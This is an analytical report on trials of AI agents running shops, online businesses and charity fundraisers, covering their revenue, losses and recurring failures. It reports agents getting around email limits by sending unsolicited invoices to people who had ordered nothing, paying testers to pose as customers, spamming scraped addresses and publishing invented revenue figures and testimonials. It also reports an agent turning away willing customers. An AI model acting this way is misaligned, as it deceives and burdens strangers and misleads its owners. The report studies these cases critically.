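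Anthropic came closest to such a comparison when it lent the shop to the Wall Street Journal. Reporters tested the set-ups from both phases in a newsroom that Anthropic did not control, and found creative ways to get things for free. Anthropic gave no profit figures for either set-up. *Andon Market, the shop run by an artificial intelligence*, Saporiti's article in the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, called the machine "socialist" and the trial a failure. The newsroom test was deliberately hostile, so it is weak evidence of takings on a normal day. But it does suggest that the healthy margins at Anthropic depended partly on customers who had stopped trying to get things for free.

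### Andon Market in San Francisco

In 2026 Andon Labs moved from office fridges to a shop. Andon Market opened on Union Street on 10 April, with an agent called Luna in charge, according to Shop Association's *AI Store Manager Makes Some Odd Choices*. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the opening. Its owners gave Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit, KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported.

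Luna's job was much harder than running a fridge. Claudius had no rent or payroll, and its customers walked past all day. Luna had to attract strangers from the street, draw up staff rotas and choose a range of goods using only text about the neighbourhood. It had access to banking, email, accounts and security cameras.

The first weeks went badly. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) described empty front windows, no price tags, four copies of a book about mushrooms and many candles. The shop had taken in only $2,000 by then, according to *When an AI agent opens a new store*, while Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* reported that Luna had spent about $13,000. A new shop normally spends more than it takes in during its first month, so these figures alone don't justify a harsh verdict.

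The later figures are more informative. In *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, Schäfer relayed a report by the German magazine Der Spiegel on roughly the first four months. Luna had sold 800 products for about $25,000 and had just under $62,000 of its budget left. Inference had cost about $26,000. The average product therefore brought in about $31 and required about $32 of inference, not counting the cost of the product itself.

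Inference is mostly a running cost, so set-up spending can't explain the loss. The shop took in about $6,250 a month, but two full-time workers at an assumed $20 an hour would cost about $6,900. Its takings would not have covered these wages even if inference and stock had been free.

The size of the loss depends on how Andon Labs accounts for revenue and inference. If revenue goes back into the budget and the budget pays for inference, the shop lost about $38,000. If Andon Labs pays for inference separately, the shop lost about $64,000. If revenue goes elsewhere and the budget pays for inference, the shop lost about $13,000. None of these figures credits Luna for unsold stock, and Andon Labs may well pay some of the rent or wages outside the budget. Nobody gave a human manager the same money and a similar shop for comparison, and many human managers lose money in their first four months.

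Luna had a good deal of freedom. In *On Running a Real Business*, it wrote that it had ordered tinned seafood and greeting cards, arranged to sell artists' work and changed employees' schedules without prior human approval. It asked the people it calls the Board for help when a checkout tool broke. An agent's description of its own independence is weak evidence, given what GPT-5 wrote about its shopping-cart tool, but other accounts of the shop are broadly consistent with Luna's.

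Luna's employees still corrected it. Luna told staff not to use price tags, so that customers would have to ask it for each price over a telephone in the shop. The staff labelled the goods anyway, though Luna still set the prices. People also made the final decision on dismissals. In August Luna recommended dismissing a worker after repeated warnings, and humans reviewed the decision and carried it out, according to Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*. Under the definition of unsupervised operation, the run would be disqualified just because staff overrode the instruction on price tags.

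### The Stockholm café

In the same month, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm managed by Mona, an agent that used Google's Gemini. Human baristas made the coffee. A café is even harder to manage in one respect, because bread and tomatoes spoil and the manager has to order the right amount nearly every day.

Mona handled the opening well. It arranged electricity and internet, opened accounts with wholesalers, advertised jobs and hired two baristas. The café took in over $4,000 in its first 14 days, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. That included two unusual deals. A customer paid $952 for 300 coffees to give away, which the café still had to make, and a startup paid $317 to have a pastry carry its name for three months. Without these deals, the café took in about $200 a day.

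*The barista is human* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026) reported that by May the café had taken in $5,700 and had less than $5,000 left of a budget of just over $21,000. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, blamed the $16,000 drop on needless supplies. This is probably wrong, because much of the money went on one-time set-up costs, and Mona's early task list included a $13,000 deposit. If the deposit came out of the budget, it accounts for about four-fifths of the drop, and the café may eventually get it back. No published breakdown separates set-up costs from running losses, so the May figures don't support either the headline about a boom or the one about looming bankruptcy.

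Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that in November the café was still not making a profit and had fewer than ten purchases on most days. Opening costs could explain little of this by then. On many days, Mona's inference cost at least as much as the café took in. Even at a generous $10 each, ten purchases would bring in $100, which is half the daily takings of the first two weeks and less than the $160 cost of one eight-hour shift at an assumed $20 an hour. Some early customers had come because they found an AI-run café amusing, and that kind of demand tends to fade.

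| Shop and period | Model | Human help | Revenue | Profit or loss | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's office, spring 2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Restocking and supply | No total published | Loss | Sales below cost, discounts |
| Seven office machines, to August 2025 | Six models | Purchase checks, regular intervention | Over $14,000 | No meaningful profit | Pleasing customers at any price |
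| Anthropic's offices, phase two, to December 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4, then 4.5 | Purchase checks, rescue from bad deals | No total published | Mostly positive margins, inference not reported | Gullibility |
| Andon Market, first four months or so, 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 at opening | Shop staff, review of dismissals | About $25,000 | Budget down about $38,000 | Poor choice of stock, weak sales |
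| Stockholm café, April to May 2026 | Gemini | Baristas | $5,700 | Budget down over $16,000, much of it set-up | Forgotten and excessive orders |
| Stockholm café, November 2026 | Gemini at opening | Baristas | Under ten purchases most days | Still no profit | Too few customers |

### Which failures shrank and which came back

Profit is a bad measure of progress across these shops, since the agents were not doing the same job. Comparing particular mistakes works better.

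AI shopkeepers have largely stopped selling below cost. Luna even errs by overpricing, and asked $48 for a history of the atomic bomb with a printed price of $25. Their eagerness to please may have lasted longer, since Schäfer still found Luna far too generous.

The agents started forgetting things again as soon as the job grew. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reported that Luna dismissed the worker in August for arriving late to 17 of 23 shifts, but had forgotten the attendance policy it had written. Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. On some days it bought too much bread, and on others it missed the order and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the limited context window, since Mona has no record of an old order once it drops out of that window. Claudius had similarly gone back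 to its discounts within days.

Better scaffolding could probably fix a good part of this. Claudius sold at a loss less often once the inventory system displayed its costs, and a list of recent orders might similarly help with Mona's glove orders. But an order history would not have prevented the orders that showed a poor grasp of how a kitchen works. Mona bought 120 eggs for a café with no stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the staff warned that they might explode. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes to replace the fresh ones in sandwiches (Willison, 2026, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*).

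Agents also still wait for someone to point out a problem. Luna's instructions are to work proactively around the clock, yet Pandey reported that the dismissal had exposed its difficulty in acting without direct prompts. This weakness can go unnoticed in an office shop, where customers send requests all day and the agent only has to respond. On a shopping street, people who dislike the stock walk past without telling the agent.

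Axel Backlund, co-founder of Andon Labs, thought that Luna could do each of a shopkeeper's tasks but might lack "a strategic element". The sales figures fit that view. Claudius ignored an offer of $100 for a $15 pack of drinks, and a year later Luna filled a shop with candles that too few people wanted. In these trials, the agents have improved least at judging what customers will pay for, and this is the one weakness for which nobody has yet proposed an obvious tool.

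## Judging online businesses that agents start and run alone

An online business avoids most of the problems that made the San Francisco store and the Stockholm café hard to run. It needs no lease, barista or fresh bread, and an agent can build a product, publish it and take payment from a single computer. If agents come to run profitable businesses unsupervised, they will probably do so online first.

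Between July and December 2026, Bottleneck Labs and Andon Labs ran three trials of AI agents running online businesses alone. The trials covered one existing app, seven agents that could make money however they liked, and fifteen new businesses. None made a profit, even before counting the cost of inference. The agents built websites and products quickly but found very few customers.

### One day in charge of an app

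In July, Bottleneck Labs put OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in charge of GutCheck, an iPhone toilet diary for people with irritable bowel syndrome. The app was already in the App Store and had 61 users. The agent, which the lab named Saul, had 24 hours, its own Mac mini and $350 to spend, and could rewrite the app's code. 褚 (2026) reported in *GPT-5.6当老板*, an article for the Chinese edition of the technology site InfoQ, that the lab had also arranged the App Store permissions beforehand so that Apple's human reviewers would not delay Saul.

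Saul started sensibly. It checked the cash, revenue, user numbers and subscriptions, found several parts of the app it could improve, and decided to spend the day finding users rather than programming. It then spent most of the day looking for somewhere to advertise. It could not get past the bot detectors on Reddit or Product Hunt, a site for launching new products, and ran into login errors on Apple's and Meta's advertising systems.

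Saul's most promising lead came from one email to Jeffrey Roberts, who founded a support group for people with the condition. Saul asked permission to mention the app in the group's forum, and Roberts agreed within hours. A bot check then kept Saul out of the forum, so it asked Roberts to write the post instead, and he agreed.

As the deadline approached, Saul behaved worse. It sent many emails to people who had signed up to test the app. It changed the price six times in the last 12 hours, starting at a reasonable $4.99 a year and ending at free. It also paid a testing service $99.50 for 50 people to try the app and offered them an incentive to buy it, in effect paying people to be customers. Along the way it lost three hours because Chrome had used up the computer's memory, which Saul apparently never noticed.

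GutCheck ended the day with 66 users, no new revenue and a balance of $250.50. The balance had fallen by $99.50, exactly the price of the testers. If all five new users came from the testing service, each cost almost $20.

Bottleneck Labs' headline loss was $447, which is $347.50 more than the fall in the balance. The difference is almost certainly the cost of inference. The lab counted inference in the loss for its next trial, and Saul read 320.7 million tokens during the day, or about 284,000 for each of its 1,129 tool calls. If so, inference cost about $1.08 per million tokens, roughly a tenth of the rate in the next trial, which would make sense if Saul was mostly rereading cached text. The $447 figure is closer to full-cost profit than the fall in the balance is.

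Saul's instructions probably explain some of its behaviour. According to 褚, they described the run as the company's final review, after which the lab would close the business and sell its assets unless revenue and user numbers had grown significantly. Unspent money and results after the deadline would not count. Few real owners would set such terms, and an agent that takes them literally should spend its budget on anything that raises the user count by the end of the day. The lab also ran the model at medium reasoning effort, so a higher setting might have done better.

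### Seven agents and eleven visitors

In September, Bottleneck Labs published a 72-hour trial in which seven agents each got $300 and the instruction "Make as much money as you can, starting now." Each ran on a different model and had its own computer, email address and account with Stripe, a payment company. The lab also added browsing tools meant to get past captchas, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. In theory, that removed much of what had stopped Saul.

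Together, the agents bought ads that appeared on people's screens 76 times. Their websites had 11 genuine visitors, none of whom became a customer. The only money the businesses received was $5 that Grok 4.5 paid itself.

Eleven visitors are too few to show whether the products were any good. Suppose that each visitor to a decent online shop has a 4% chance of buying. The chance that all 11 leave without buying is:

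0.96^11 ≈ 0.64

A competent shop with this many visitors would make no sales about two-thirds of the time. The agents failed before anyone had really judged what they were selling.

The agents put more effort into email, sending 2,797 messages. If each message had had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leading to a sale, the agents would have had about a 94% chance of making at least one. This calculation is rough because some messages went to the same people, but it suggests that almost nobody wanted what the agents were offering by email.

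Grok 4.5 set up ApplyBoost, a service that rewrote CVs. It collected about 780 email addresses from discussions on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, including one where people post that they are looking for work. Some recipients replied "STOP" to its emails. One started a public thread to ask who else was getting them, because they were arriving about three times a day.

Qwen 3.8, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, built a service called CodeProbe that checks publicly available code for problems. It emailed free reports to programmers until it reached its sending limit, then paid for a second email service and sent 113 more messages before that service blocked it too. Stripe emails a customer whenever a business issues an invoice, and these emails didn't count towards Qwen's limits, so it sent 50 invoices, for between $49 and $599 each, to people who had ordered nothing. In its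 reasoning, it considered whether this was too aggressive and decided that an invoice was a legitimate way to follow up a free report. Grok 4.5 hit its own email limit and did the same on a smaller scale. The two models' invoices totalled $12,431, of which $12,350 was Qwen's.

Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents when it found out and cancelled the invoices before anyone paid, so those two runs don't count as unsupervised. If a few recipients had paid without checking, Qwen might have been the only one of the seven to end the trial with a profit.

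Nearly all of the other agents chose to sleep, or pause their own work, for most of the 72 hours. Muse, Meta's model, slept for more than 40 hours in a row. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote to 20 people, offering to repair their web pages within 48 hours, and none of them replied. Sleeping saves money on inference, and a business owner may have to wait for answers, but an agent that gets no replies needs to find another way to reach customers instead of waiting longer.

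The trial's one encouraging result was that Qwen persuaded a programmer to recommend CodeProbe on X in return for a free report, which the programmer called useful. As with Saul's email to Roberts, a personal exchange with one suitable person achieved more than the mass mailing.

### Fifteen businesses with $1,000 each

Andon Labs tried newer models with more money in *Make Me a Million-Bench*, or MMM-Bench. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each thought up and launched five businesses. According to Faisal, every business had $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card, Stripe, web hosting, a browser and email. The agents could also create helper agents. The businesses opened on 30 November and ran for 77 hours.

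Andon Labs set stricter rules than Bottleneck Labs. The agents could contact only people who had approached them first, and had to offer easy refunds, deliver within 24 hours and sell something that customers couldn't get just by asking a chatbot. Faisal wrote that the rules allowed no human help, but also that Astra filed 21 requests for it and that Neon completed tasks the other models had sent to a person. People may have handled some chores, which would count as labour rather than supervision if they made no business decisions.

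All 15 businesses lost money, $2,742 in total. They made 12 sales, worth $825.91 altogether. In the table, spending is each model's revenue plus its loss.

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Neon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 0 | 11 | 1 |
| Revenue | $0 | $697.91 | $128 |
| Spending, without inference | $447 | about $1,711 | about $1,410 |
| Total loss | $447 | $1,013 | $1,282 |
| Average loss per business | $89 | $203 | $256 |
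| Revenue per dollar spent | 0 cents | 41 cents | 9 cents |

(Astra's total loss matches the headline loss from Saul's day with GutCheck only by coincidence.)

None of these losses includes the cost of inference. If inference cost about $400 per agent, as it did in Bottleneck Labs' 72-hour trial, Fable's average loss would be about $600 instead of $203.

### Why the model that sold nothing came first

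Andon Labs ranked the models by average profit. When every business loses money, the one that spends least usually does best on that measure, and Astra spent only $65 per business on advertising. It also refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf, and it applied the 24-hour delivery rule so strictly that it turned away people who wanted to pay. Faisal quoted Andon Labs' explanation that Astra won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy".

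Astra did not quite do nothing. An idle agent would have lost $0 and beaten every business in the trial.

The individual results show that the ranking penalises effort. Astra's best business, Exhibit Volume, lost $18 and had no customers. Fable's Same Day Funeral Programs was the worst of all 15, losing $503, yet it took in $338 from two customers, the highest revenue in the trial.

If a dollar of spending brings in 41 cents, an owner should want an agent to stop. But a ranking by profit can't distinguish an agent that correctly sees no opportunity from one that couldn't sell if it had one, and turning away willing customers looks more like an inability to sell. The agents' instructions also matter. Saul, which ran on an earlier OpenAI model, was told that unspent money was worthless, and it bought fake customers. Astra's unspent money counted towards its score, and it barely advertised.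 Neither result is strong evidence of how the same models would behave for an owner who wanted steady growth over a year.

Revenue per dollar spent is the more useful column for a forecaster. By that measure, Fable was well ahead of Neon, and Astra came last. Even Fable would have needed about two and a half times as much revenue per dollar spent to break even, before counting inference costs.

### What a normal conversion rate would change

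Every sale in MMM-Bench came through Google Ads, which charges a business each time someone clicks its ad. Faisal gave Fable's conversion rate, the share of clicks that end in a purchase, as 1.7%, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. This raises the question of whether Fable would have made money at a 4% conversion rate.

Eleven sales at 1.7% imply about 647 clicks, and the average sale was worth $63.45. Fable's result before inference is then:

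profit = clicks × conversion rate × average price − spending

647 × 0.017 × $63.45 − $1,711 ≈ −$1,013

With a conversion rate of 4%, revenue rises from $698 to about $1,642:

647 × 0.04 × $63.45 − $1,711 ≈ −$69

Fable would have made about 26 sales instead of 11 and still lost a little money. It needed a conversion rate of about 4.2% to break even.

This calculation assumes that Fable gets the same number of clicks for the same money, that customers pay the same average price, and that an extra sale costs nothing. The last assumption is generous, because each sale adds card fees and, for printed products, printing costs. The calculation also leaves out inference costs. If each of the five businesses used $400 of inference, Fable would need a conversion rate of about 9%, more than twice the human rate.

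The 4% is also a demanding comparison, since many businesses run by people have reviews, returning customers and recognised names. A human seller with a three-day-old website might not reach it either. With only 11 sales, Fable's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.9% to 3%, so it is probably below 4%, but the size of the gap is quite uncertain.

Fable's five businesses performed very differently. One, Rescheck Desk, sold energy-code reports, which builders need for permits. It made four sales worth $316 and lost $134, so it must have spent about $450. If its conversion rate was also 1.7%, raising that rate to 4% would have brought its revenue to about $744 and its profit to about $294 before inference costs. At 4%, the funeral business would have come close to breaking even, with revenue of about $795 and spending of $841. The other three businesses took in only about $44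 between them and would have lost more than $300 even at the higher rate.

A human owner with these results might close the three weak businesses and put the money into permit reports. That would be reasonable, but four sales could easily be luck, and anyone who picks the most promising of 15 businesses after seeing the results will tend to pick a lucky one. Andon Labs concluded, in Faisal's summary, that leading models can't yet run a profitable business alone but are getting close. The permit business fits that description if inference is cheap, but most of the other 14 don't.

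### Finding customers is the weak point

The same model can appear to run a business very well when someone else supplies the customers. Andon Labs reports that in *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation of running a vending machine, GPT-5.6 Sol turns $500 into an average of $9,619 over a year. It earned nothing running GutCheck. That run lasted a day rather than a simulated year, but the work was also different. Customers come to the simulated machine every day, as Anthropic's employees came to Claudius's fridge, whereas GutCheck's agent had to find customers among people who had never heard of the app.

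The agents rarely had trouble building a product. Saul made several useful changes to GutCheck's code, Qwen's reports impressed at least one programmer, and all three models in MMM-Bench got five businesses online. Rogue Agents' *Building in public with AI agents* (2026), narrated by an AI persona, describes a similar pattern in a small project with more human involvement. Three agents and a human founder produced a website, a free guide, a blog and a series of welcome emails, but by 15 October they had no sign-ups and no revenue. Nothing was on sale yet, which explains the lack of revenue, but nobody outside the project had downloaded the free guide either.

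An agent on that project had also filled the website with invented signs of success, including 847 members, $4,720 in monthly revenue and three testimonials from people who didn't exist. The figures were placeholders, and the founder didn't catch them before they went online. Saul's paid testers also created the appearance of demand without real demand, but were more expensive. User numbers and testimonials are therefore poor evidence that an agent's business is working, and payments from strangers are much better evidence.

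The main obstacle seems to have changed over the three trials. Saul could hardly reach anyone, because websites blocked it and its advertising accounts didn't work. The seven agents had better tools and could email thousands of people, but chose people who had no interest in buying. In MMM-Bench, Fable could buy advertising and got about 650 clicks, but too few of those visitors bought anything. This is progress, because ordinary businesses also struggle with low conversion rates and can work on them by changing the page, the price or the product.

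It is hard to tell how much of the progress came from better models. Fable 5.2 is newer than anything Bottleneck Labs tested, but it also had more than three times as much money per business and a working advertising account. Running GPT-5.6 Sol under MMM-Bench's rules would help separate the effect of the model from the effect of these better conditions, in the same way as running an old model in the rebuilt office shop.

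### How the ban on cold outreach changed the results

Cold outreach means contacting people who haven't asked to hear from a business. Bottleneck Labs allowed it, and its agents relied on it heavily. Andon Labs banned it, so its agents could either pay for advertising or wait for customers to find them. A new website is unlikely to rank well in search results within 77 hours, so in practice they had to pay for advertising.

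The ban made the losses in MMM-Bench larger and more accurate, because email costs the sender almost nothing and puts most of the burden on the people who have to deal with it. The agents in the 72-hour trial spent an average of $51 each on transactions and sold nothing, but the same results in MMM-Bench would have ranked them above Astra, which lost $89 per business. An agent that has to buy its clicks pays for the attention it gets, so its accounts show what each customer cost.

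The agents probably lost few sales to the ban, since 2,797 emails had produced none. But the ban also ruled out the careful cold outreach that had worked, such as Saul's message to Roberts and Qwen's offer of a free report to the programmer who recommended it. Many new business owners find their first customers this way. Someone selling permit reports would start by calling local builders, but Fable had to wait for builders to search for the service and click on an advertisement.

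A fairer rule might allow each business a few individual messages a day, perhaps 20, and end the run if the agent writes again to anyone who has asked it to stop. That would test whether the agent can choose the right people to contact, which is a large part of selling. It would also keep the number of unwanted messages low enough for the experimenters to read them all.

### What a few days cannot show

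New businesses often lose money for months before they break even, so one would expect both good and bad businesses to show a loss after three days. The owner pays for the website and the first advertisements at the start, while reviews, recommendations and repeat orders come later.

Repeat orders could change how we judge some of Fable's businesses. Rescheck Desk spent about $112 to win each customer and received an average of $79, a loss of about $33. If a builder came back for a second report without clicking on another advertisement, that loss would become a gain of about $46. The funeral business spent about $420 per customer on sales averaging $169, and few families will need another funeral programme soon. Both businesses were losing money after 77 hours, but a six-month trial would probably show that Rescheck Desk had a chance of making a profit.

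More time wouldn't necessarily help the agents overall, because it could expose problems that have little time to appear in three days. The trial took place at the start of the Christmas season, and a business like Fable's Santa Picked Up can expect its demand to collapse on 26 December. An agent that runs a website for months could also forget what it has promised customers, much as Luna forgot its attendance policy.

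Inference costs also keep growing while the owner waits for repeat orders. At $400 every three days, an agent uses about $4,000 of inference a month. Rescheck Desk would have to sell about 50 reports a month to cover that, before any advertising. It sold four in 77 hours, a rate of about 37 a month. The business would need more customers, higher prices or much cheaper inference, and a longer trial would show whether the agent could get them before its $1,000 ran out.

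## Comparing two charity fundraisers run by AI agents

Raising money for charity is mostly a matter of finding people and persuading them to give, which is the part of business that the agents selling online did worst. AI Digest has given agents this task twice in its AI Village. The agents raised $1,984 in spring 2025, and much more capable models raised $510 in about as many hours in April 2026.

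### The two campaigns

The Village began with a proposal by Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, to give 100 agents a computer each and stream what they did. AI Digest tried it with four agents. Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* reports that the agents worked for about two hours a day over 30 days and raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International, a nutrition and eye-health charity, and $503 for the Malaria Consortium.

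Claude 3.7 Sonnet did most of the useful work. It set up the first donation page, ran a Twitter account, sent out a press release and took questions from the public. GPT-4o kept putting itself to sleep, and Reddit suspended o1's account. AI Digest replaced every agent except Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a newer model during the 2025 fundraiser, so no single set of models raised the whole total.

The second campaign marked the Village's first anniversary, on 2 April 2026, and raised money for Doctors Without Borders. *FINAL COUNTDOWN*, a post by one of the agents (gemini-3-1-pro, 2026), lists the team as GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Donors paid the charity directly, so the donations were not income the agents controlled.

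### Dollars per hour

The 2025 agents ran for 60 hours, which gives:

$1,984 ÷ 60 hours ≈ $33 an hour for the group

$33.07 ÷ 4 agents ≈ $8.27 per agent-hour

The AI Digest timeline lists a slightly longer campaign of 66 hours, which would lower these figures to about $30 and $7.52. The timeline uses the term "agent hours" for the time the Village was running, without multiplying by the number of agents. Treating 66 as the combined total for four agents would make each one look four times as productive as it was.

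The 2026 fundraiser is better counted as the work of four agents, with two more, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6, joining for the last few days. gemini-3-1-pro's *How 12 AI Agents Collaborated to Raise $205 for Doctors Without Borders* gives a team of 12, but that seems to be roughly the whole Village. AI Digest had put its most capable models in one chat room and the others in a second. When the next goal began on 27 April, the kickoff message in AI Digest's *Build your own interactive world!* (2026) mentioned the fundraiser only for the first room. The second room had been choosing its own goals.

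The Village ran for four hours each weekday, or about 68 hours over the 17 weekdays from 2 to 24 April. That fits AI Digest's stated aim of giving both campaigns similar hours.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total raised | $1,984 | $510 |
| Agents at any one time | Four | Four, then six for about three days |
| Running time | 60 to 66 hours | About 68 hours |
| Raised per hour by the group | $30 to $33 | About $7.50 |
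| Raised per agent-hour | $7.52 to $8.27 | $1.72 to $1.88 |
| Public chat with the agents | Open | Closed |
| Contacting strangers | No approval step | Only with approval |

The whole 2026 team thus raised less per hour than the average single agent had in 2025.

These rates are fine for comparing the two campaigns, but they can't be treated as wages, because the number of people willing to donate doesn't grow with the hours the agents work. Kozobarich reports in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that the Village has since grown to 27 agents running for eight hours a day. If $8.27 per agent-hour were a wage, they would raise nearly $1,800 a day, almost as much as the entire 2025 campaign.

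The campaign probably also cost more than it raised. Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* put the Village's computing and infrastructure costs at around $10,000 a month in June 2026, when it had just over 15 agents. If each agent cost the same, four of them would have cost about $2,000 over the 17 days, or four times what the campaign raised. The strongest models tend to be the most expensive, so the true figure may be higher.

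### What changed besides the models

*More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) attributes the drop in donations mainly to a loss of interest. In 2025, donations came mainly from people watching the agents, and fewer people were excited to follow along in 2026. By then many people used AI agents at work, and an AI-run fundraiser was no longer much of a novelty.

The donors' own comments support this explanation. Five of them left messages on the donation page, which claude.opus.46.model (2026) titled *AI Village Turns 1*. All five congratulated the agents, but only two mentioned the charity or the cause. One wrote, "Anything that thinks is my brother." Another gift came jointly from a Claude agent and its human user, after the agent had talked to the Village about identity. These donors seem to have given money to encourage an experiment they liked. In *My pitch for the AI Village*,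 a supporter announced a $100,000 donation to the project itself, about fifty times what its agents had just raised.

AI Digest had also closed the public chat, which let anyone watching message the agents from April to August 2025. Visitors distracted the agents with cat videos, maths homework and the idea of opening an OnlyFans page, but they also helped when the agents got stuck. Claude 3.7 Sonnet once wrote a thank-you email to donors, invented an address to send it to, and needed a person to explain why it wouldn't go through. Viewers who have helped an agent are presumably also more likely to donate to its fundraiser.

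The agents also needed permission to approach strangers. Binksmith explains that AI Digest approves a message only if it should substantially benefit the recipient, since agents often overestimated that benefit or ignored it. On Christmas Day 2025, while pursuing "random acts of kindness", the agents had sent the programmer Rob Pike an unwelcome thank-you email, as Willison recounted. The rule is sensible, but it especially restricts fundraising, because few people benefit from being asked for money. Getting approval also took time. According to a summary that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote for AI Digest, a new tool for requesting approval lost every request the agents made on 14 April.

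Agents didn't need approval to contact other AIs, and they had already spent a week in late March doing so for the goal described in AI Digest's *Interact with other AI agents outside the Village!*. They continued during the fundraiser and aimed most of their promotion at AIs. On ClawPrint, a small blogging site for agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village* (gemini-3-1-pro, 2026) describes posting on such sites while the team waited for its approvals.

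The outreach rule and the misdirected promotion overlap as causes, because the agents might have spent less time writing to machines if AI Digest had let them write to people freely. But free access to strangers would not necessarily have raised much money, since Bottleneck Labs' agents could email anyone and sold nothing.

Another handicap was that the agents had the wrong target. They had seen $232 on one of the 2025 donation pages and mistaken it for the whole year's total. On 10 April they celebrated beating it and asked for another $15 to reach $250. AI Digest corrected them on 14 April, about halfway through the campaign. It is hard to say how much the mistake mattered, since their own donation page had a goal of $5,000 all along.

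The later fundraiser also had a different recipient, Doctors Without Borders, which is much better known to the public than the two charities supported in 2025. But GiveWell, which evaluates charities for donors, has long recommended programmes run by both of those charities, and both are popular in the effective altruism movement. Willison describes the Village's parent organisation as loosely affiliated with that movement, so the people most likely to be watching may have preferred the 2025 charities.

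### Better work that brought in less

The 2026 agents could do much more than the agents of a year earlier, which had struggled to share an image with one another. They made a 29-page campaign site, two YouTube videos, a trivia quiz and a memory game about medical supplies, and held a live question session for donors.

The timing of the donations suggests that the site, videos and games didn't bring in much money. The campaign had raised $300 by 14 April, after eight working days. The agents then learned the true target, and AI Digest urged them to be more creative. Over the next nine working days, they made most of the site, videos and games and raised another $210. The first donors to any appeal are probably the easiest to find, so donations might have fallen further without the later work. But that work didn't remove whatever was holding donations back.

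The Village's other projects ran into the same problem. In June 2026, a team published the first version of a first-aid website within eleven minutes and expanded it to fourteen topics within a week. When AI Digest asked whether it was working, every agent on the team put the site's measured reach at about zero, according to AI Digest's *Reduce global suffering as much as you can!* (2026). In October 2025, agents built a benefits eligibility checker and emailed more than 50 charities about it, but none replied, according to AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025).

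The 2026 agents were also partly to blame, because they were poor at choosing an audience that had money, which is a basic fundraising skill. In 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attracted hundreds of Twitter followers. In 2026, GPT-5.4 ran the account and barely reached ten followers, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose slogans Tekofsky much preferred, was posting them on a message board for agents. The team divided the work this way itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed that agents on these sites were talking in circles and made a note to avoid the threads, but when it later condensed its memory, the note became a warning about "context collapse within the simulation".

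The agents also still relied on people to correct them. GPT-5.4 assumed it couldn't open a YouTube channel until a supporter, Minuteandone, told it that it could. The same supporter pointed out broken links and complained that an automatic thank-you generator felt like lying. Because the agents had this help and needed human approval for outreach, the 2026 campaign doesn't count as unsupervised operation, although Tekofsky describes it as showing their "fully autonomous capabilities".

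### How income can fall while capability rises

The total that a campaign raises is the product of three numbers:

donations = people who see the appeal × share who give × average gift

Better agents can raise the second number and perhaps the third. Suppose the 2026 campaign was twice as persuasive as the first, so that twice the share of viewers gave, and the average gift stayed the same. If only an eighth as many potential donors saw it, the total would still fall to a quarter:

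2 × 1/8 = 1/4

That is almost exactly the actual drop, from $1,984 to $510, or 26% of the earlier total. The doubling and the eighth are invented, and many other pairs of numbers would fit equally well, including some in which the newer agents were less persuasive. We can't tell from the totals alone which pair is right.

Chance also affects campaigns this small. In 2026, 17 donors gave an average of $30 each, and the last three gave $160 in total. A single $500 gift would have nearly doubled the amount raised. But closing the whole $1,474 gap would have taken about 49 more average gifts, so bad luck in 2026 is unlikely to be the full explanation.

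The 2025 result was a poor basis for forecasting. Someone who started from $33 an hour and assumed that better models would earn more would have been wrong by a factor of at least four. The first AI-run fundraiser could attract people who wanted to see an AI run a fundraiser, but the second had far less of that appeal. Novelty can also draw customers to the first AI shop or café. If agents ever run thousands of shops, hardly anyone will visit one just to see an AI run it, so estimates of what a routine business would earn should exclude income from curiosity.

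The 26% figure shouldn't be used as a standard discount for novelty, because too much else changed at the same time. A more practical check is whether customers would have paid the same if a person had been running the business. Someone who bought a permit report from Fable's Rescheck Desk probably would have, but most of the donors who left comments probably wouldn't have.

Tekofsky asks whether the 2025 models were better fundraisers than the 2026 ones and answers "Obviously not!", adding that the Village is a field experiment that can't neatly isolate causes. The warning is right, and the two totals aren't evidence that agents are getting worse. But "obviously" is too strong, because although the newer agents were plainly better at building things, their ability to raise money remains unmeasured. Tekofsky also gave these explanations after seeing the result. If every rise in income is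 credited to better agents and every fall is attributed to a change in the audience, no fundraiser could ever be evidence against the agents. Experimenters can avoid this by predicting beforehand how much a smaller audience or a stricter rule will reduce donations.

### A fairer repeat

The simplest improvement would be to run older and newer models at the same time, so that both face the same public mood. AI Digest could have done this in April 2026 by also giving the fundraising goal to four of the older models in its second room.

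Both teams would need the same charity, target, hours and rules for contacting people, and either both or neither would have an open chat. Both would start with new social media accounts, since a year-old account would already have followers. AI Digest could send each visitor from the Village's website to one of the two donation pages at random, so that neither team gets a friendlier audience. It would count those visitors' gifts separately from gifts by people who had never heard of the Village, because gifts from the second group are a better guide to commercial skill. A team of human volunteers working the same hours would show how much competent people could raise for that charity that month.

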